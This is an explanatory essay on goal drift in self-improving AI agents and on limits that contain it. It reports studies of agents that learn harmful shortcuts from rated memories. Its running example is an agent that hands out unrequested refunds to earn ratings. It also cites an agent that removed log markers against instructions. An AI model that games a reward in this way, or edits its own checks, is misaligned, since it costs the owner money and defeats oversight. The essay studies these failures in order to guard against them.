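Most of these results show agents becoming less cautious, but an agent that stops refusing harmful requests hasn't necessarily adopted harm as a goal. The tool results are also weak evidence of drift, because an agent that writes an insecure program from the start hasn't drifted from anything. But all four routes began with an ordinary attempt to get better at a task, and safety was not part of the score.

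### Refunds that earn good ratings

What an agent pursues changes most clearly through its memory. Shao and colleagues give the example of a service agent that learns to offer refunds because refunds bring good feedback.

Suppose the mail agent saves each conversation with the action it took and the customer's rating out of five. After a month, it has 30 cases about late parcels. In ten, the parcel was lost and the agent rightly refunded the order, and the average rating was 4.9. In the other 20, it explained the delay and gave a new delivery date, and the average rating was 3.9.

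Then a customer asks where her rake is. The agent looks up the most similar cases, sees that refunds got the best ratings, and offers her £25 she hasn't asked for. The rake arrives the next day and she gives the agent five stars. If 40 customers a day ask about late parcels and get the same offer, the shop loses £1,000 a day.

The memory also becomes more one-sided. Refunds make up 10 of the 30 cases at first, 50 of 70 after one day, and 90 of 110 after two. Soon most of the cases the agent looks up will be refunds with high ratings, and it will have little to compare them with.

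This problem is harder to find than the false "Delivery is free" note, which could be checked against the price list. Here, every record is true because the customers did get refunds and give five stars, so the agent would find no mistakes by checking its notes against the original conversations. The shop's accounts would show the problem, but only to someone who thinks money matters as well as ratings.

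The agent gradually came to rank its actions by customers' ratings, so its objective came from its surroundings, not from rewriting its own goal. A realistic agent in Everitt's sense would have avoided this if its goal had been to give correct replies. If its goal had been to get good ratings from the start, it would have learned the same habit and protected it.

Shao and colleagues ran a simulated service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. According to the logs, it then made granting such refunds a rule. Ten questions are a coarse measure, but this sudden change is quite unlike the gradual decline during self-training.

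### The same test with newer models

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), repeated the memory test with 11 newer models. They used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained past actions with feedback and a new request, and another model judged whether the response was unsafe. The averages over the 11 models were:

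| Area | Unsafe without memory | Unsafe with memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Customer service had the largest increase, and the warning helped least there in relative terms. In sales, much of the problem existed before the agents had any memory.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe response in any of the 40 cases, with or without memory. The other ten models were unsafe in at least 90% of the service cases once they had memory. The result therefore depends on the model's dispositions as well as on the misleading record. An earlier Claude model was among those that often took the harmful shortcut in the 2025 study, so this tendency can change between versions.

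Liu and colleagues found that agents reused their own tools unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases and adopted malicious outside code in 82% to 95%. They report that both rates were zero before self-improvement, but an agent that hasn't yet made or collected any tools has none to misuse. They also let agents edit their own settings after taking part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and report that this may not have made the agents less safe.

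The two studies aren't independent, since they share several researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and use similar cases. The researchers also designed the past experiences so that a harmful shortcut had worked. The results are good evidence that many models will follow such a record, but they don't show how likely the owner's customers are to produce one.

### Is drift always bad?

People who work on open-ended systems want them to depart somewhat from the original plan, because a system that produces only what its designers had in mind isn't making discoveries. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* whether anyone can make such a system safe without taking away its creativity.

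An agent's ideal objective, explicit incentives and agent incentives can differ. The ideal objective is what the designer hopes to get, including that nobody is harmed. The explicit incentives are what the search rewards. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue once they can learn for themselves. In an ordinary search, the reward usually follows directly from the ideal objective, as when a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the reward is often only a guess about what might lead to interesting results, such as novelty or survival, which makes the outcome harder to control.

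Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as their main example. Evolution produced human intelligence by rewarding survival and reproduction, without rewarding intelligence directly. People came to pursue things that had helped their ancestors reproduce, such as sex and rich food, but also invented birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what we value, including justice, love and intellectual work, exists because people could go beyond evolution's incentives. A society that deliberately maximised reproduction would eliminate most of these things. It could therefore even be desirable for agents produced by an open-ended search to develop goals beyond the search's reward.

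This is a good argument against tying a powerful system forever to a crude reward, but it relies on the human view of the result. The shop owner's position is closer to evolution's, because she started the process and may not share the values of what it produces. She would be delighted if the mail agent outgrew customer ratings and came to care about honest service, but it could just as well come to care about elegant filing.

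According to Shao and colleagues, Sheth and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the danger, stressing how hard it is to predict open-ended AI and keep it aligned with what people want. An owner can approve a change in advance only if she can roughly foresee its effects, which is harder when the system is designed to keep surprising her.

Ecoffet and colleagues compare a society where scientists study whatever they like and publish everything with one where a central agency decides what each scientist may study and share. Scientists in the free society might publish the design of a weapon, while those under the agency might discover very little. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the right balance between freedom and control, and they think it may be impossible to predict an open-ended system's results from its starting conditions.

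They also suggest that such systems may have higher-level regularities. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if evolution ran again from the beginning, it probably wouldn't produce human-level intelligence. The evidence on whether evolution is repeatable is mixed, but the owner of a mail agent can rerun it. She could start five copies from the same notes, give each the same month of old messages, and compare what they become. If all five start handing out refunds, the drift is predictable even though nobody planned it, and she can guard against it. If one hands out refunds, another writes essays and a third stops replying to complaints, she would learn little from testing a single copy about what the agent in her shop will do.

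## Setting limits on what an agent may change

The owner can restrict what her agent does even if she can't predict how it will drift. She can limit which parts of itself it edits, how much those edits can change it, and how much time and access it gets. She can also decide who holds the test and the old versions, and when the agent must stop.

### Which parts the agent may edit

The mail agent may edit its notes, tools and instructions, but the risks differ. A wrong note misinforms customers until somebody deletes it, while a faulty change to the refund tool could pay out money all night. The owner could let the agent edit its notes freely but only draft changes to its tools, which the programmer would then install.

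The agent should not be able to change its permissions or its acceptance rule. AERA's designers protected the part that manages its drives, and *RSI-Env* used a separate control program to accept new versions. The shop's computer has to block forbidden edits, because instructions alone aren't enough. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments removed the log markers despite being told not to.

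An agent that can edit only its notes can still change its own behavior a great deal. For example, a single note telling it to refund every late parcel would change when it uses the refund tool, even though the tool's code stayed the same.

### How far the edits can take it

A limit can also apply to everything the agent could become through its edits. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that without such a limit, an agent may keep improving by its own measure until it loses any guarantee of learning from its data.

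Suppose the mail agent predicts whether a customer will want a refund by applying a single cut-off to the parcel's delay in days. Ten past customers with ten different delays could have answered yes or no in 1,024 ways. A single cut-off can reproduce only 20 of them, so a perfect fit to all ten customers is unlikely to be luck. If the agent then switches to a polynomial of degree nine, its prediction can change between yes and no nine times as the delay increases. It can now reproduce all 1,024 patterns, so a perfect fit to the ten customers is no evidence about the eleventh.

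The VC dimension measures this kind of capacity as the largest number of cases for which a family of rules can reproduce every possible pattern of answers. It is 2 for the cut-offs and 10 for the polynomials.

Wang and colleagues use a standard definition of learnability. Somebody picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The family is learnable if some number of examples is always enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that:

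error of the chosen rule ≤ error of the best rule in the family + ε

The same number of examples must be enough whatever process produces them. A family of rules can be learnable and still useless. If its best rule is wrong 30% of the time, the agent is only guaranteed an error rate close to 30%.

An agent that edits itself can move from one family of rules to another, so Wang and colleagues combine all the families that its edits could lead to. They prove that this combined family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately doesn't guarantee that. An agent that holds one rule at a time has a VC dimension of zero at each step, but if it may swap that rule for any other, the combined family has an infinite VC dimension.

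Each step towards losing the guarantee can look like progress. Raising a polynomial's degree never worsens its best fit to the old records, so an agent that scores itself on those records has no reason to refuse the change. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent will add capacity forever if such an edit is always available and its utility includes a bonus for capacity. Few owners would reward capacity directly, but an agent preparing for unlisted needs might count every new ability as a gain. Without the bonus, the agent might stop adding capacity, but it is not guaranteed to.

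### Two gates, and what they cost

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it meets two conditions. It must stay within a family of rules whose capacity, K, the designer capped beforehand, and it must lower the error rate on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ. ε is the largest likely difference between the measured and true error rates of any rule in the family. Even if the measurements overstate the old rule's error rate by ε and understate the new rule's by ε, the true error rate still falls by at least τ.

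Suppose the agent's error rate is 10%, the best rule in the family has an error rate of 4%, and τ is one percentage point. The agent can then make at most six changes. It may reuse the same validation data every night, because ε already covers every rule it could choose. This holds only if nobody used those data to choose the family or the thresholds.

The rule needs a lot of data. For n validation messages, and apart from a constant factor:

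ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

With the constant set to 1, K at 10 and δ at 5%, an ε of three points requires about 14,400 graded messages, or 72 days of the shop's mail. The owner could cap K by limiting how much text the agent may write. If the agent can edit at most 1,000 characters of 8 bits each, there are about 2^8,000 possible versions, so K is at most about 8,000 for a yes-or-no decision. With K at 8,000, the same ε would require about 120 years of mail.

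An agent without the guarantee may still succeed. Wang and colleagues point out that large neural networks often learn far better than worst-case results suggest. The theorem also assumes independent examples from an unchanging source, but the mail agent's replies change what customers write next. Nobody has a reliable way to measure the capacity of an agent whose tools, notes and procedures all change together.

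For safety, the main gap is that the theorem takes the measure of error as given. If a low customer rating counts as an error, for example, an agent with little capacity can quickly and reliably learn a very simple rule such as "refund every late parcel".

### Keeping the agent open to correction

In a second paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) extend the argument to safety by treating people's corrections as data. Testing an agent's behaviour shows what it does now, but an agent that edits itself can change how it responds to future corrections. They call an agent teachable if, after any edits it may make to itself, it can still take in new information from people and apply it generally.

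Suppose the owner corrects five replies that offered refunds for late parcels. A teachable agent would stop offering those refunds to anyone. An agent with plenty of memory could instead store an exception for each of the five customers and keep refunding everyone else, and it would still pass if the owner retested only those five cases.

The agent could also become less teachable without any wish to resist her. It could give ratings more weight than corrections, stop recording whether a parcel was late or lost, or even adopt an acceptance rule that rejects any edit that would make it easier to correct.

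Wang and colleagues propose a "learnability floor", under which the system rejects any edit, even a useful one, that makes the agent too unresponsive to correction. The owner could test this by correcting five replies and counting how many of 20 similar messages the agent then handles better. If the count falls from 14 to 6 after a round of edits, she should restore the earlier version, even if that version scores no higher on ordinary tests.

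The experiment is small, uses artificial data, and tests a classifier that did not edit itself. One version had a cap on the total size of its training steps, and another continued to 2.4 times that total. Both were about equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The same correction then raised accuracy on new cases by 0.50 points for the first version and 0.44 for the second. The reported spread was 0.39 and 0.33 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

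The argument doesn't depend on that result, and the test with 20 similar messages would be worth running anyway. But an agent that learns easily from corrections also learns easily from wrong ones, so the owner needs to control who can correct it.

### Who holds the test and the old versions

The two gates work only if the agent can't loosen them. If it may edit its acceptance rule, that edit has to pass a second rule, which also needs protection. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this regress and don't claim to have solved it. In the shop, the programmer can end the regress by keeping the rule and the test on a computer the agent can't write to.

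The agent should also be unable to change the dated versions of its notes, because it might delete the one the owner needs while tidying its files. Undoing a bad note is easy the next morning but harder after a week. If the agent wrongly writes "Delivery is free" on Monday and bases a note about bulk orders on it on Wednesday, deleting Monday's note leaves Wednesday's in place. Restoring Sunday's version removes both, but also every good change made since. If each note links to its sources, the owner can find and remove just those two, but she still has to honour or withdraw what the agent promised customers.

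*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system in which outsiders control the evaluator. The system handles complaints in seven regions for Keeta, a food-delivery business owned by the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own that would keep learning from its mistakes.

An outside model continuously inspects the conversations of Keeta's model for mistakes. A separate review must confirm each mistake from the dialogue, the tool results and the policy in force at the time, so Keeta's model doesn't decide what counts as one. The system then looks for the cause. If the cause is a policy document or a tool, people fix it so that the model doesn't learn to work around it.

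If the model is at fault, the system cuts the conversation off at the first wrong decision. Another model writes the smallest correction justified by the information available at that moment, and an independent check must approve it. Keeta's model then answers again from that point, and training moves its answer towards what a copy of the model would say after seeing the correction.

Jiang and colleagues don't use customer ratings as a training reward, because most customers leave none and a late delivery can lower a rating no matter how well the agent replies. Leaving ratings out of the reward also removes the direct incentive that led the mail agent to hand out refunds.

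Each new version faces 559 simulated cases. A refund counts only if the agent actually made it in the simulated order system, whatever it told the customer. The outside model then inspects the conversations for faults, and the two results form one score:

score = ½ × (% of cases passed + 100 − % with a confirmed fault)

Before release, a new version must at least match the current one, hold up in a live comparison with GPT-5.4 and get a person's approval. People do not approve every correction.

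| Version | Cases passed | Confirmed faults | Score | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 93.0% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.6 points |
| After 1 round | 93.1% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.0 points |
| After 4 rounds | 95.2% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.3 points |
| After 5 rounds | 94.1% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | 96.10 | n/a |

Confirmed faults fell by more than two-thirds. The last two differences in satisfaction aren't statistically significant, so customers seem to be about as satisfied as they were with GPT-5.4. Full replacement would cut the cost per service order by 70.5%. After the first round, however, the test score rose while the satisfaction gap widened, so a higher score didn't reliably mean happier customers.

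Some of the final improvement may be due to luck, because the team tried four training settings on the same 559 cases and deployed the best one. The figures also come from the company and its research partners.

One rejected version had an even lower fault rate, 1.88%, because it handed customers to a human in its first reply, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. If Keeta had measured only the fault rate, this version would have looked better than the one it deployed.

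### Idle time and access

The mail agent is already limited to four hours a night, but limiting how many edits it tests may matter more. The best of forty worthless edits will usually score higher, by chance, than the best of ten. A spending cap also stops the agent from raising its score by spending more money.

The agent needs to read old messages for its nightly review, but it doesn't need to send new ones or pay refunds. If it works on a copy of the records, its mistakes stay in the copy until morning. These limits would also stop it from warning 40 customers about a broken-down van, so the owner might let it send one delay notice that she has written in advance.

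### When the agent has to stop

In Stroganov's experiment, some models stopped after one or two versions and others kept rewriting themselves, so the harness should enforce the stopping rule. Stopping at the first decline would be too strict, because an agent with a 60% chance of improving in each round has only a 0.6% chance of improving ten times in a row.

That calculation comes from Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, who combine several rules. Their system stops when quality has changed by less than 0.01 for three rounds in a row, when a fall from the best result becomes too likely, or when an answer meets none of its fixed constraints. It also stops after a maximum number of rounds, or when a measure called the Goal Drift Index gets too high:

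index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each part of the index measures how far the current answers are from the first version's, so it can register small changes that add up over successive versions. The meaning part uses a model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then compares those numbers. The distribution part does the same for a whole set of recent answers. The structure part compares features such as length and the use of lists, and the vocabulary part compares how often each word occurs.

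People labelled a few answers as drifted or not. Sahoo and colleagues then chose the weights that best separated the two groups, and a threshold of 0.44, which balanced missed drift against false alarms. The paper gives the size of this calibration set as 18 tasks in one place and six in another, and either is very small.

Sahoo and colleagues then ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds each. Average quality rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three areas. But they didn't run the same tasks without monitoring, so we can't tell whether the monitoring kept drift low. In one passage they also report that 27.5% of tasks converged, while in another they report 91.5%.

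A more basic objection is that all four parts measure text, so the index can miss a change in what the agent does. Suppose the mail agent used to give customers with late parcels a new delivery date and now gives them a refund, in a message that is otherwise the same. Suppose it also starts answering Polish customers in Polish, with the same information in a list. The scores might be:

| Change | Meaning | Distribution | Structure | Vocabulary | Index |
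|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund instead of a date | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Same answer, in Polish and as a list | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The index would stop the agent for the harmless change but not for the expensive one. Similarly, the index averaged 0.35 in the truthfulness tasks, well below the threshold, even though the checks on fixed constraints found 91 cases of fabrication.

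Checks like those would suit the shop better. The owner could count refunds per hundred late parcels, which would reveal the new habit no matter how the agent worded its replies.

### The instruction, written twice

The owner's original instruction was:

> Make yourself better.

A bounded version could be:

For example, a business owner could ask an agent to get better at answering customers within set limits. The agent may edit its notes and draft changes to its tools and instructions, but it may not edit its permissions, the test, the old versions or the limits themselves. It may keep a change only if the change gives more correct replies on the programmer's test, which the agent can't see. It must drop any change that puts a wrong price, refund or safety warning into a test reply that was right before. Each night it may use at most four hours and £5 and test at most five changes, working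 on a copy of the records. It must stop for the week after three nights without an accepted change, and stop at once and tell the owner if it refunds more than half of all late parcels. It must ask the owner before it changes the tone or length of replies or settles a case that the business's policies don't cover, and it may ask at most three questions a day.

| Line | What it prevents | What it costs |
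|---|---|---|
| 1. Editable parts | The agent giving itself access or deleting the evidence of a mistake | Tool repairs wait for the programmer |
| 2. Protected test | The agent raising its score by rewriting the checklist | Grading 100 new messages a week takes over three hours, at two minutes each |
| 3. Forbidden regressions | Better average replies at the price of a dangerous or expensive mistake | The agent loses a change that fixes forty replies and spoils one |
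| 4. Budget | Rising bills, lucky winners and messages sent at night | A large repair takes several nights |
| 5. Stopping rule | Endless rewriting and a growing refund habit | The agent may stop just before a useful change, or because many parcels really are lost |
| 6. Questions | The model's own tastes deciding how the shop treats people | The owner has to answer, and some improvements wait until she does |

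The harness has to enforce the first five lines, because an agent can ignore a limit that exists only as text. The sixth is harder to enforce because the agent must recognise that a case falls outside the policies. The bounded version also leaves "better" undefined. Whoever chooses and grades the test messages largely decides what "better" means, so the owner should do the grading herself.

### What limits take from an open-ended agent

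Limits this tight could remove the main benefit of leaving the direction open. A ban on lower scores would have ended the lineage that produced the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent. At Keeta, three of the five updates, including the one that produced the final model, did worse than the previous version on one of the two measures.

Fixed limits can also miss new dangers. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, built a system that writes its own small programs to check whether an agent's actions are safe. Restricting it to a fixed list of risks reduced the share of its alarms that were correct from 90% to 54%.

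But the same study also supports limits. For two of the models Yang and colleagues tested, a language model judged that more than 20% of the new safety programs contained security flaws. In one set of programming tasks, the share with flaws fell from 45% to 8% after a separate agent audited and repaired the programs. The system could keep inventing safety programs because the separate agent inspected them before use.

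The owner can likewise separate drafting changes from using them. On a copy of the shop's records, the agent could try almost anything within its budget and keep versions that currently score badly. The strict limits would apply only to changes that reach customers.

This answers only part of the objection. Some ideas can be judged only by how real customers respond, and the test can't reward a kind of good service that nobody thought to include. The owner could try such an idea on 10 of the 200 daily messages for a week and read the replies herself, but she would still miss some good ideas. That is acceptable for a shop, since one bad refund habit could cost it £1,000 a day. The case for loose limits is stronger for a research system whose results people can check before anyone uses them.
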